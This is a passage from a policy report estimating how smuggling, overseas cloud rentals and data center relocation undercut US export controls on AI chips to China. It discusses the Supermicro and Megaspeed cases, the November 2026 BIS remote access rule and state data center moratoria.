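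The best available figure for the ceiling on smuggled compute is Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 of 480,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 189,000 to 1.3 million. Smuggled compute tripled from 2024, while the number of chips rose by only two thirds, from 169,000 to 280,000, so each new chip generation raises the ceiling even if smugglers move no more chips. Smuggling's dependence on a few large operations could lower the ceiling, if the known cases are at all typical.

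### The Supermicro case

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment of three men connected to a server manufacturer, according to the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. Yih-Shyan Liaw co-founded the company, Ruei-Tsang Chang managed sales in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun worked for it as a contractor. The indictment does not name the manufacturer, but Reuters reports that it is widely believed to be Supermicro.

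Prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that most of those ordered at the defendants' direction went on to China. They give a specific amount for only some of these shipments, at least $510 million between late April and mid-May 2025, according to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*. Epoch AI's assumption that at least half of the $2.5 billion reached China is therefore partly an interpretation of the prosecutors' broader statements.

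Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on October 8, 2026, including conspiracy to violate export controls and obstruction of justice. His sentencing is due in September 2027. Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Patel (2026) reports in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* that Liaw's trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027, but no other source confirms the new date. Chang remains a fugitive. Supermicro is not a defendant. The company says an independent review cleared its current senior managers of knowing about the scheme (UA.News, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*).

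Sun's plea makes it much more likely that the scheme existed but does not establish how large it was. A trial might do so, because prosecutors would have to present shipping and payment records. Until then, the largest entry in every recent estimate of the trade rests mostly on allegations.

### The Megaspeed investigations

The evidence against Megaspeed, which rents computing power to Chinese companies, is weaker. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia found servers equivalent to about 86,000 chips at the company's sites. Epoch AI lists the difference of 50,000. Those chips may have gone to China, or they may have been in storage, in transit or at a site the count didn't cover.

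The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, according to the Justice Department's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice on Megaspeed* (2026). Commerce requested Nvidia's sales records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* notes that the statement of November 17, 2026 announced no charges.

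Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Nvidia said in December 2025 that its review had found no diversion and that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders, according to UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*. But C4ADS concluded that some of Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China. Singapore is investigating whether Megaspeed made false declarations about servers sent to Malaysia, and Malaysia is investigating whether the chips later left the country.

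Even the effect of the "no sell" list is disputed. The New York Times reported that a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments for eight months afterwards, while Nvidia says the Commerce Department had given permission. Tom's Hardware reports both claims in *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*.

### Enforcement and chip tracking

American enforcement has increased. By November 2026 the Justice Department had charged 17 people in six investigations since the start of the Trump administration. The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) describes the newest large case, an arrest on October 1 over servers worth more than $300 million. The charges are still allegations. The case became public five months after Epoch AI published its estimate. If the shipments took place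 in 2024 or 2025, it would rank third by value on Epoch AI's list.

Such delays are normal, and they give smugglers time to do a lot of business. About 29 months passed between the alleged start of the Supermicro scheme and the indictment, and the Megaspeed investigation has run for close to two years, or longer, without charges. Diplomacy can also affect enforcement. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* reports that the Treasury secretary accused the Commerce Department of acting late against Megaspeed, and that President Trump suggested the delay may have been meant to protect relations with China.

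Malaysia has required permits for moving advanced American AI chips since 2025. Its customs officers seized 72 servers at Kuala Lumpur's airport in June 2026 (The Straits Times, *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*) and another 30 in October. Officials link at least five cases, together worth more than 100 million ringgit (about $24 million), to one syndicate (Reuters, *AI chips worth $15.5 million seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says*). Their total value is less than 1% of the gap in the Malaysian trade data for the previous two years. Seizures on that scale raise smugglers' costs but are unlikely to stop the trade.

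The November 2026 US rule on remote access also added license requirements for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The requirements may slow diversion through those countries, but they also mean more paperwork for legitimate data centers there. Buyers in other countries could take over some of the trade.

CNAS proposes a more direct remedy, in which chip designers would add software that lets owners prove a chip is not in China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security would make export licenses conditional on periodic proof. Sellers would also have to notify the bureau whenever a controlled chip changes country or owner. With both measures, a regulator who found 50,000 chips missing could identify each one and see who last owned it. Bills in the US Senate would also have the Commerce Department track AI chips.

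Location checks would be most useful for chips sold after the rule began. They would do little about chips already in China, and a chip that stops responding may be broken rather than smuggled. But even incomplete checks would bring the detection rate, the weakest number in all these estimates, closer to a measurement. CNAS also recommends rewards for whistleblowers and a 64% larger budget for the bureau. The bureau's enforcement arm had $55 million a year, well under half of what smugglers earned from the three reported cases.

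### Whether smuggling defeats the controls

CNAS argues that smuggling has probably been large enough to significantly undermine the American controls. Smugglers deal in the best chips, which matter most for training. CNAS estimates that smuggled chips made up about 10% of the training capacity China acquired in 2024 (range 1% to 40%), and the share has probably grown since. ChinaTalk found that China had imported about as much compute illegally as legally. At the top of Epoch AI's range, smuggled chips would make up most of the AI compute in China.

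Smuggled chips are most likely a minority of China's supply, and they cost more than legal ones. Epoch AI's median estimate is that they provide about a third of the compute inside China. ChinaTalk's estimate is lower, at a quarter of the compute inside China, or 16% of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies can use when chips rented abroad are included.

Neither side's percentages measure how much of the lost legal supply smuggling has replaced, which is the relevant quantity. China legally imported about 460,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. At Epoch AI's median estimate, smuggling replaced more than half of the loss only if China would have imported less than about 1.8 million without the controls. China obtained roughly 3 million by all routes, including its own chips and rented ones, despite the higher costs. Without the controls, its legal imports would probably have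 been well above 1.8 million, unless most of the Chinese-made and rented compute would have existed anyway. Smuggling has therefore likely offset a substantial part of the controls' effect, but less than half.

The size of individual orders further weakens the case that smuggling can supply frontier training. The training run in the previous section would need about 146,000 H100s for 100 days. The 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents could complete four or five such runs if one developer owned them all. But the largest order with a known buyer-side price was for 4,800 chips, about 3% of what one run requires. The servers in the Supermicro case could have formed much larger clusters, but nobody has published who received them.

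The controls do much less to stop a university laboratory or defense institute that wants ten chips, since that many is a small expense for it even at twice the normal price.

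## Contracts and capacity estimates for chips rented abroad

Smuggled chips rarely seem to reach one buyer in the numbers that frontier training needs. A Chinese developer that wants thousands of new Nvidia chips in one place can instead rent them in a Malaysian or Japanese data center and control the training run remotely from China. Data center companies treated such rentals as legal until November 2026, when the US government extended its chip rules to cover them.

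### Why the chip rules did not stop renting

American export controls apply to goods, software and technical information that cross a border or change hands. When a company in Shanghai rents time on a server in Malaysia, the chips stay in Malaysia and the customer receives only the results. In January 2009, years before the first chip rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised that providing computing power over a network was not subject to its regulations. It confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

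Tan (2026) points out in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that BIS could still have restricted renting indirectly, by attaching conditions to export licenses that limited whom a foreign data center may serve, but that it had not done so. Such conditions only work where a chip needs a license, and BIS did not require one for exports to Malaysia, Singapore or Indonesia.

The AI Diffusion Rule would have given the US government a say over nearly any foreign cluster large enough for frontier training. *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), published by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) on January 15, revised the chip controls and added a new control on the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of certain advanced closed models. Its worldwide license requirement had exceptions that depended on the country and the size of the order.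 A customer could receive chips with a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 26.9 million a year, or roughly 1,700 advanced chips, without a license. BIS's decision in May 2025 not to enforce the rule removed the main legal threat to foreign companies that rent chips to Chinese customers.

The decision also caused confusion about an older requirement. Since November 17, 2023, exporters had needed a license to send advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever the company was located. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved this requirement to another part of the regulations, and exporters asked whether the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had stopped enforcing it along with the rest of the rule. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (May 31, 2026) stated that the requirement still applied. It added that genuine data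 center operators did not have to stop using chips they already had, "until further notice."

A Chinese company therefore could not buy B200s for its own site in Malaysia without a license. The guidance did not mention Malaysian companies that bought the chips and rented them to Chinese customers. This explains why most of the deals were rentals. *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*, a 2025 Financial Times report carried by the Irish Times, describes Chinese companies signing leases for data centers that non-Chinese companies own and operate.

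### Deals with known customers

Chip counts are available for only a few of these deals. The table converts those counts at 2.5 H100-equivalents per Blackwell chip, the ratio Epoch AI uses for the B200.

| Customer | Where the chips are | Chips | H100-equivalents | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech | Indonesia | about 2,300 Blackwell chips | 5,750 | reported November 2025 |
| Tencent | a Japanese cloud provider | 15,000 B200s | 37,500 | December 2025 |
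| Alibaba and ByteDance | several sites in Southeast Asia | no published count | unknown | reported 2025 |

INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, uses its 2,300 chips to train AI systems for finance and science. The training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the section on weaker chips would take 58,000 B200s for 100 days, about 25 times as many chips as INF Tech has. In 8.6 months, the longest that a run normally makes sense, INF Tech could complete about a tenth of it. Tan considers 2,300 chips enough to adapt a frontier model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one, which overstates the gap.

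Tencent's contract is much more significant, because 15,000 B200s could complete about two thirds of the run in the same 8.6 months. This assumes that the chips are in one cluster with fast links and that Tencent uses them all for training. Whether either is true is not public.

Alibaba and ByteDance probably rent more than either of those companies. Two people with direct knowledge told the Financial Times that both were training their latest language models in Southeast Asia. ByteDance works with the American company Oracle at a site in Johor, Malaysia. That site is the largest source of uncertainty in ChinaTalk's estimate of China's rented compute. ByteDance has also worked with Nvidia through Aolani Cloud, according to Wall Street Journal reporting that ChinaTalk cites.

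DeepSeek was an exception in the Financial Times report. The report's sources said the company trained its models in China on Nvidia chips it had bought before the American bans. The later claim that DeepSeek used Blackwell chips, discussed in the section on weaker chips, would contradict this if it means that DeepSeek trained its models on them.

### What renting costs

Tencent's contract is worth $1.2 billion, or $80,000 per chip. Tan does not give the contract's length, which is needed to calculate the hourly price. If the chips are available around the clock, the price per chip-hour would be $3.04 over three years, $1.83 over five years and $1.30 over seven years. Many Chinese customers in Southeast Asia have reserved capacity for five to seven years, but Tencent's Japanese deal may be different.

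The price can be compared with a rough estimate of the cost of owning the same hardware. A B200 costs about $37,300. If a complete server costs 1.5 times as much as its chips, as the reported H100 prices in the previous section suggest, the hardware costs about $56,000 per chip. Each chip in an Nvidia rack draws about 2 kilowatts. At an assumed $100 per megawatt-hour, with 8% added for cooling, five years of electricity would cost $9,500 per chip.

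If the contract runs for five years and the hardware is worthless at the end, owning the hardware would cost about $65,500 per chip, and Tencent would be paying 1.2 times that. After a three-year contract, the provider would still have a server worth two fifths of its original value. Ownership would then cost about $39,300 per chip, and Tencent would be paying twice that. Both estimates leave out the building, the network between servers, staff and interest.

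A ratio between 1.2 and 2 would not be unusual for a customer that faces no restrictions, since Cottier and colleagues found that training at public cloud prices costs about twice as much as training on owned hardware. There is no clear sign, then, that Tencent paid extra because it is Chinese. But large, long contracts usually come at a discount, and the provider could have withheld that discount from Tencent. Measuring the cost premium would require the price that an American or Japanese customer paid for a similar cluster on the same terms. A premium close to 1 is plausible because many data center companies own these chips and compete for tenants, but this is an inference from one contract.

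Renting abroad also has drawbacks besides the price. Chinese technology companies are not allowed to move private data out of the country, so a developer that adapts a model to a Chinese client's data has to do that work in China. If the US government changes the rules, a developer partway through a seven-year contract could lose access to the chips, and probably some of its money.

### How quickly training moved abroad

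The Financial Times's sources said offshore training had increased steadily since April 2025, when Washington restricted the H20. INF Tech's use of chips in Indonesia became public about seven months after the restriction, and Tencent made its deal about a month later. Renting abroad therefore gave companies access to thousands of chips within about eight months.

The first rentals came before Tencent's contract. Business Standard, citing Nikkei Asia, reports that data centers in Southeast Asia have increasingly rented capacity to Chinese customers since the first chip rule of October 2022. A response time measured from that rule would be shorter for the first use and much longer for large-scale use, since Tencent's contract came 38 months after the rule.

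As with smuggling, the H20 restriction probably did not cause most of the growth after April 2025. Developers had done little training on the H20, and the Blackwell chips that Nvidia had just begun to ship would have attracted them anyway. BIS also abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule in May. Because all of this happened within about five months, the timing cannot separate their effects.

Eight months is still a reasonable estimate of how long developers need to move training into data centers that already exist or are nearly finished. Southeast Asia had such data centers because companies had been building there for years, partly for Chinese tenants. A developer that had to wait for a new building and a grid connection would need longer.

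### How much compute Chinese companies rent

ChinaTalk's median estimate from spring 2026 is that Chinese companies can use 1,026,000 H100-equivalents abroad, with a range from 600,000 to 1.8 million. This is larger than its estimate for any other source, including Chinese-made chips (904,000) and smuggled ones (452,000).

ChinaTalk estimated this capacity with a Monte Carlo simulation, like the ones for smuggling. It set a range for each known cluster that Chinese companies have built or reserved abroad, then added ranges for data centers in America, Europe and the rest of Asia, based on tender documents and press reports. It multiplied the result by a factor to account for undiscovered rentals. INF Tech's range is narrow because its chip count is known, while the ranges for ByteDance, Alibaba and other large customers are wide.

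The INF Tech and Tencent deals total about 43,000 H100-equivalents, or 4% of the median. Almost all of the rest depends on assumptions about clusters of unknown size. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud companies what share of their computing power serves Chinese customers, and none would answer.

A colleague at ChinaTalk independently estimated how much compute China would need to train and serve its models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. This partly supports the total, making a figure such as ten million less likely. It does little to confirm the rented part, because a lower estimate for rentals and a higher one for smuggling could give the same sum.

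The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecasts that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Business Standard. On ChinaTalk's figures, the share was already 36% in the spring of 2026. If the 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China stay fixed, ChinaTalk's range for rentals corresponds to a share between 25% and 50%, so the Institute's forecast for 2026 is at the bottom of that range.

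The date may explain part of the difference. Huawei planned to ship between 660,000 and 960,000 H100-equivalents in 2026. Adding those to the compute inside China would reduce ChinaTalk's estimate of the rented share to between 27% and 29% by the end of the year if rentals did not grow. But the Institute expects rentals to grow faster than the rest of China's compute, so it must have started from a smaller number. The most likely reason is the treatment of undiscovered rentals, since an estimate that counts only known clusters would be well below one that multiplies them to account for the others.

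Neither figure is a leakage rate, because Chinese companies also use data centers in Southeast Asia to serve customers outside China, and some of that capacity would be there without any chip rule. Suppose China would have imported 3 million H100-equivalents without the controls, instead of about 460,000. If all of the rented compute replaced lost imports, the leakage rate through this route would be 40%. If half of it would have been abroad anyway, the rate would be 20%. The 3 million is invented, and a higher figure would lower both rates.

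The delay in sending data over long distances is a weak reason to doubt, as ChinaTalk does, that Chinese developers can use this compute for large training runs. During training, the chips exchange data with each other inside the data center, while the developer in China only has to send instructions and collect results. Distance would matter if a developer tried to spread one run across several countries. A reader commenting on the ChinaTalk article also pointed out that distance matters little, and suggested that Chinese limits on exporting user data were a bigger obstacle. Reports that Alibaba and ByteDance train their latest models in Southeast Asia also contradict ChinaTalk's view.

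ChinaTalk's figure of a million H100-equivalents covers what Chinese companies have already rented, and without a rule they could rent more. American cloud companies are investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to Tan, and much of the region's new capacity already has Chinese customers. If there were no rule, the limit for Chinese companies would depend mostly on how much capacity data center owners could build and how much of it they could get by outbidding other tenants.

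### The remote access rule of November 2026

News reports and law firms have given different dates for the rule meant to end this. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced it in a press release dated November 15, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), and filed the text for public inspection on November 16. Jones Day gives November 19 as the date of issue. The text, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), makes the rule effective on publication in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that it was published on November 19. Because it is an interim final rule, it took effect before the public could comment. Comments are open until January 19, 2027.

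The central provision covers data centers anywhere outside the United States that provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or any of 22 countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia. Anyone who exports advanced chips, or transfers them within a foreign country, needs a license if they know the chips will go to such a data center. BIS will decide on license applications case by case.

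An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so it takes 758 of them to exceed the threshold. It takes 334 B200s, at 36,000 each, or five of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. Tencent's 15,000 B200s have a combined TPP 45 times the threshold.

The threshold of 758 H100s is very little for frontier training. At 40% utilization, that many chips would produce about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 8.6 months, a little over 1% of the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run. The threshold is also less than half of what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive each year without a license.

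BIS counts computing power across "linked data centers," meaning separate sites that share work and resources as one system, even if they are connected only digitally. An operator therefore can't stay below the limit by dividing a cluster into small sites that still work together. Unlinked sites count separately, but they are of little use for a single training run and would be more useful for serving finished models.

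The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. If a data center in Thailand starts renting to Chinese customers above the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within the country, and the operator needs a license. An exporter is supposed to obtain the data center's own checks on its customers and their owners. If the data center won't provide these, BIS presumes that the exporter knew about the forbidden use unless the exporter resolves the doubt before the sale.

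Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that a license may also be necessary for indirect access, where a data center rents to a non-Chinese customer that trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one.

Data centers that were already providing a "significant volume" of compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. BIS did not define "significant." A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) suggests the term probably includes anything above 12 million TPP. Operators who continue without a license face "future export restrictions." These would be serious for a company that needs new Nvidia chips every year, but less so for one that already has all the chips it needs for its current contracts.

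A separate provision requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their use. Companies with an American parent are exempt if their supplier files monthly reports with BIS. When it reviews applications, BIS will consider how well each country controls its own exports, according to the National Law Review (2026). The provision mainly targets smuggling, but it also gives BIS control over the supply of new chips to non-American companies that rent them out in those countries. Japan is not on the list, so only the data center provision applies to Tencent's supplier.

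BIS also made it harder for Chinese chip designers to have advanced processors made at foreign factories, which is how Huawei had obtained dies from Taiwan. It formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule as well.

### What the rule leaves out

The most important gap is in the United States. National Law Review explains that the new provision applies only to exports and to transfers within foreign countries, so it doesn't cover chips that stay in American data centers. Chinese companies can still rent those chips unless another restriction applies to them. Tan thinks Chinese companies probably already do this but prefer other countries, where the US government has less power to collect intelligence on them. He warned in May 2026 that restricting only foreign data centers would encourage them to consider American ones.

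American cloud companies are exempt from the five-country license requirement, but Microsoft or Oracle still needs a license to serve large Chinese customers from a site it operates in Malaysia.

The rule also exempts "commercial recommender systems," which rank products, videos or other content for users. The exemption applies only if the Chinese customer uses the chips for nothing else, and the supplier has to report the arrangement to BIS. Systems that generate text, images or software do not qualify. ByteDance and Alibaba both rely heavily on recommendation, so they could keep some foreign capacity under the exemption. The same chips can often run either kind of system, so BIS would need a way to verify what they are running.

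The new provision does not restrict rentals of less than 12 million TPP, of chips too weak to fall under the American controls, or of Chinese-made chips abroad. Few Chinese-made chips are abroad for now because Chinese manufacturers can barely meet demand at home.

### The dispute over legal authority

BIS regulates exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and it is unclear whether the Act allows BIS to regulate a service. BIS had advised for years that computing services were outside its rules, and it had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have explicitly given it this power. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore questions whether BIS has authority for every part of the rule.

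An earlier version of the bill passed the House of Representatives in 2024 and stalled in the Senate. A revised version passed the House by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026 (Li 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*) but has not become law. It would define remote access as a kind of export, which would let BIS restrict data centers inside the United States as well. Companies that broke the resulting rules could face civil and criminal penalties.

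BIS tried to avoid the problem by regulating the hardware. Formally, a license covers the export or transfer of a chip for a certain use, and controls on how a buyer will use a product are an established part of export law. This argument is strongest for new shipments and weaker for chips that have been in Malaysia for two years, because only the customer changes and the chips stay where they are. WilmerHale also notes that BIS never identified which existing prohibition the 90-day licenses would lift.

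The dispute over past rentals may cost data centers more. BIS now says its 2023 rule on chips exported "for an entity" based in China has always applied if a Chinese company bought the chips or remotely used more than half of a data center's compute. It advises companies that broke the rule to report themselves.

The two tests give different results. If a Chinese company rents 600 of the 1,000 H100s in a data center, it is below the new threshold but has more than half of the compute, so BIS would consider the older requirement violated. If it rents 2,000 of 10,000 H100s, only the new provision applies.

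The claim about the past is hard to reconcile with BIS's conduct. BIS left its 2009 and 2014 advice in place, and in May 2026 it told genuine operators that they could continue to use their chips. In the new rule, it describes the data center provision as "a logical extension of existing controls," which implies that the old controls did not go as far. But the words "for an entity" are broad enough to include someone who pays for a whole cluster and uses it remotely, so a court could accept BIS's reading for dedicated clusters, which would mean that some of the largest rentals were unlawful from the start.

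This also makes the 90-day process risky for data centers, which have to disclose their Chinese customers when they apply for a license. BIS might treat that information as evidence of an earlier violation, so some operators may prefer to drop those customers.

BIS stated that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the government was divided. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. If BIS did not want the rule, it may not enforce it vigorously.

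### Early responses

The licensing decisions due around February 2027 will be the first reliable evidence of the rule's effect. So far, only a few developments suggest how companies and governments will react.

In November, before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister announced that data centers would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Washington threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and further limits on chips, and such records would help Malaysia show that it is not tolerating it.

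Chinese developers had good reason to book capacity early, because the House vote in January gave them ten months' notice that a restriction might come. But only data centers already serving Chinese customers on November 19 qualify for the 90 days, so a contract for a cluster not yet running would not have helped them under this provision. The rule took effect four days after the press release, leaving too little time to install a large cluster after the announcement. If there was a rush, it should appear in contracts from the first ten months of 2026. Tencent's deal came a month before the House vote, so it is poor evidence of a rush.

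Developers who lose their foreign clusters will have trouble replacing them. ChinaTalk estimates the capacity rented abroad at about a million H100-equivalents, which is more than the combined computing power of the AI chips Huawei planned to ship in 2026, and Huawei's existing customers want those chips too. Smuggled chips cost more and come in smaller batches. American data centers are the only alternative with enough modern chips, but a company that moved there would depend on Congress continuing to allow such rentals.

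### The case for and against cloud controls

Supporters of a ban on renting argue that forbidding the sale of a chip makes no sense if the same customer can rent it. Mike Lawler, the congressman who sponsored the Remote Access Security Act, calls cloud rentals the "weakest link" in the export controls. The volume estimates support his view, since renting probably provides more compute than smuggling. Renting also gives developers whole clusters of the newest chips. Supporters expect a ban to make Washington's offers of licensed chips more valuable in negotiations with Beijing.

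Opponents reply that the United States can use this measure only once. Holding it in reserve would have let Washington cut China's AI capacity quickly if Chinese systems became more dangerous. Once Chinese companies have moved their work to domestic chips, the threat of ending rentals has little effect. This is a serious argument if a crisis seems more likely in a few years than now. But the threat was already weakening, because Beijing had been pressing companies to use Chinese chips even while renting was legal.

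China might also retaliate. When the United States extended its export controls to majority-owned Chinese subsidiaries in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, and both sides then suspended their measures for a year. American weapons makers depend on magnets, and China controls 93% of the world's magnet manufacturing. A similar response to the remote access rule could harm the United States more than slowing a few training runs would help it.

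Another objection is that foreign data centers will buy Chinese chips to avoid American paperwork. Tan concedes that Chinese suppliers have few chips to export now. The risk should grow with Huawei's production, so it matters more for a permanent rule than for one that lasts two or three years.

Enforcement is the main practical difficulty. BIS was already struggling to check shipments of physical chips, and it now has to find out who is behind the customers of data centers worldwide. Tan suggested requiring licenses only for clusters large enough to train frontier models, but BIS set its threshold far lower. The lower threshold makes it harder to assemble a large cluster from small rentals, but it also gives BIS many cases to review that have nothing to do with frontier training.

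Some opponents of the rule would rather monitor Chinese developers than exclude them. American intelligence agencies can legally obtain information about foreign customers from American cloud companies, which can technically monitor what those customers run. This argument applies best to data centers in the United States, which the rule leaves open. If a Chinese developer moves its training from Johor to Texas, it keeps its compute, but the US government can see much more of what it is doing.

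## Data center projects after power limits and construction bans

At the start of 2021, the Malaysian state of Johor had about 10 megawatts of data center capacity. Three years later, companies had built or planned 150 times as much, partly because neighboring Singapore had stopped approving new data centers. American states and counties are now refusing permits and grid connections too. How much of the refused capacity companies will build elsewhere, and how soon, depends on what the alternatives cost and how many other places also refuse.

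### Singapore and Johor

Singapore stopped approving data centers in 2019 because they used so much electricity and water. Operators noticed that they could no longer get permits, but the government didn't acknowledge the pause until late 2020, according to a trade-press history that BeBeez republished. The pause ended in 2022.

The Singapore figures below come from iTnews Asia's *Singapore's new data centre rules may not fulfil local demand*, Rajah & Tann Asia's *Building Green Data Centres* (2022) and Linklaters' *Singapore announces at least 300 megawatts increase in data centre capacity*. The Johor figures come from W.Media's *Johor* and from the research firm DC Byte (2024).

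| Date | Singapore | Johor |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–2020 | about 150 MW added per year | |
| 2019 | approvals stop | |
| 2020 | | first data center completed |
| 2021 | about 1,000 MW in operation | 10 MW at the start of the year |
| April 2022 | | the operator GDS breaks ground on a campus |
| February 2024 | | more than 1,500 MW, including planned sites |
| May 2024 | government plans at least 300 MW more | |

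Singapore's pause did not stop projects that already had approval. JLL, a property consultancy, lists a Google data center that opened in August 2022 and a Meta one due in 2023. The shortage of new capacity therefore probably began around the time the pause ended. It continued afterwards because the government allowed only 60 MW of new capacity a year, according to MetProperty's *Johor Emerges as Data Centre Hotspot as Singapore Hits Capacity Wall*.

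Johor's first data center opened so soon after Singapore stopped approving new ones that its owner had probably planned it before the pause. The GDS campus is better evidence that developers responded to the pause. Its construction began roughly three years after the pause started, or about 18 months after the government admitted to it. Bitcoin miners needed only about six months to replace the capacity they lost in China.

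A leakage rate calculated from these figures would be far too high. Johor's total grew by about 1,490 MW. Assuming Singapore would otherwise have added 150 MW a year, it lost 450 MW during the pause and another 180 MW in the two years under the cap, or 630 MW in total. Dividing Johor's growth by Singapore's loss gives 237%, but companies cannot have moved more projects than Singapore turned away.

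Both numbers are unreliable. DC Byte's total for Johor includes sites under construction, commitments and early plans as well as working data centers, and some of Johor's growth came from Chinese tenants and the AI boom. Singapore might also have grown faster than before if it had kept issuing permits. If it had added 300 MW a year, the lost capacity would be about 1,380 MW. Even if all the lost capacity went to Johor, it would account for between two fifths and nine tenths of Johor's growth, depending on the baseline. Some went elsewhere, including to the Indonesian island of Batam, which had 285 MW according to an estimate in Borneo Bulletin's *Singapore's data centre investment prospects dim, says report*.

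Moving may not have raised the companies' costs, since electricity and labor are cheaper in Johor and Batam than in Singapore. They did give up a location in the region's main business and network hub, which matters for some services but very little for training.

### The American pauses of 2026

| Place | Period | What the pause stops | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | from July 14, 2026, up to one year | environmental permits for sites of 50 MW or more | smaller sites, applications already complete |
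| Texas | from August 3, 2026, until an audit ends | new connections to the main state grid | sites with their own power, areas on other grids |
| Loudoun County, Virginia | September 15, 2026, to September 2027 | new applications for data centers and substations | sites with earlier approval |
| Aurora, Colorado | November 23, 2026, to September 30, 2027, at the latest | review of applications in much of the city | land to the east |

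New York had few planned projects to lose. It had 148 data centers but only six more in planning in February, according to Pew Research Center figures in Reason's *New York Becomes the First State To Ban New Data Centers* (2026). The largest known project at risk is a 500-megawatt site in Genesee County. The industry group Tech:NYC warned in WXXI News' *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* (2026) that a year's pause would encourage companies to invest elsewhere, but like Digital Realty, it did not name a project that would leave.

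A Maine bill would have paused data center permits until November 2027. The governor vetoed it because it did not exempt one project with strong local support, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026).

Three companies are known to have abandoned projects in places that were considering or adopting restrictions. Amazon gave up a large data center in Loudoun County in late October (ServerNews' *Округ Лаудон в «Аллее дата-центров» ввёл годовой мораторий на подачу заявок*). Vantage dropped a 500-megawatt project in Aurora (OUT FRONT Magazine's *Aurora Hits Pause on New Data Centers After Intense Resident Pushback*). The developer White Rose Partners withdrew its plans for Prosper, Texas, in September, hours before the town council was due to discuss them (CBS News' *Denton City Council unanimously approves 90-day data center moratorium*).

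None of these withdrawals is a documented relocation. The companies did not announce replacement sites and may have built nothing in place of the abandoned projects. The pauses may not have caused the withdrawals either, since local opposition seems to have been enough. Amazon withdrew before Loudoun's board voted, Vantage's withdrawal became public on the evening of Aurora's vote, and Prosper had only been discussing the project.

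The clearest documented response is a rush to apply. Microsoft filed for a data center of about 385,000 square feet in Aurora hours before the pause took effect there. Loudoun's board prevented such a rush by backdating its November decision to September 15. New Mexico is giving companies much more warning. Its governor-elect promised in September to pause large projects on her first day in office, and legislators are discussing an 18-month moratorium for the session that begins in January, according to KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026). Companies that expect to need a site there have good reason to apply now, so a promised pause can bring projects forward.

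Local governments may also lose revenue if they keep the bans. Loudoun has 245 data centers in operation or under construction and expects them to provide $1.3 billion in the 2027 budget, 40% of its revenue. Its pause stops only new applications, so it doesn't affect that income. A permanent ban would eventually reduce the revenue growth the county has come to rely on.

### Connection queues and real projects

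The Texas pause affects far more proposed capacity than anyone will build. Developers had asked to connect more than 1,800 projects, about 90% of them data centers, to the grid run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT). The requests totaled 474 gigawatts. The highest demand ever recorded on that grid was 91 gigawatts, in July 2026 (Casper, 2026, *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*).

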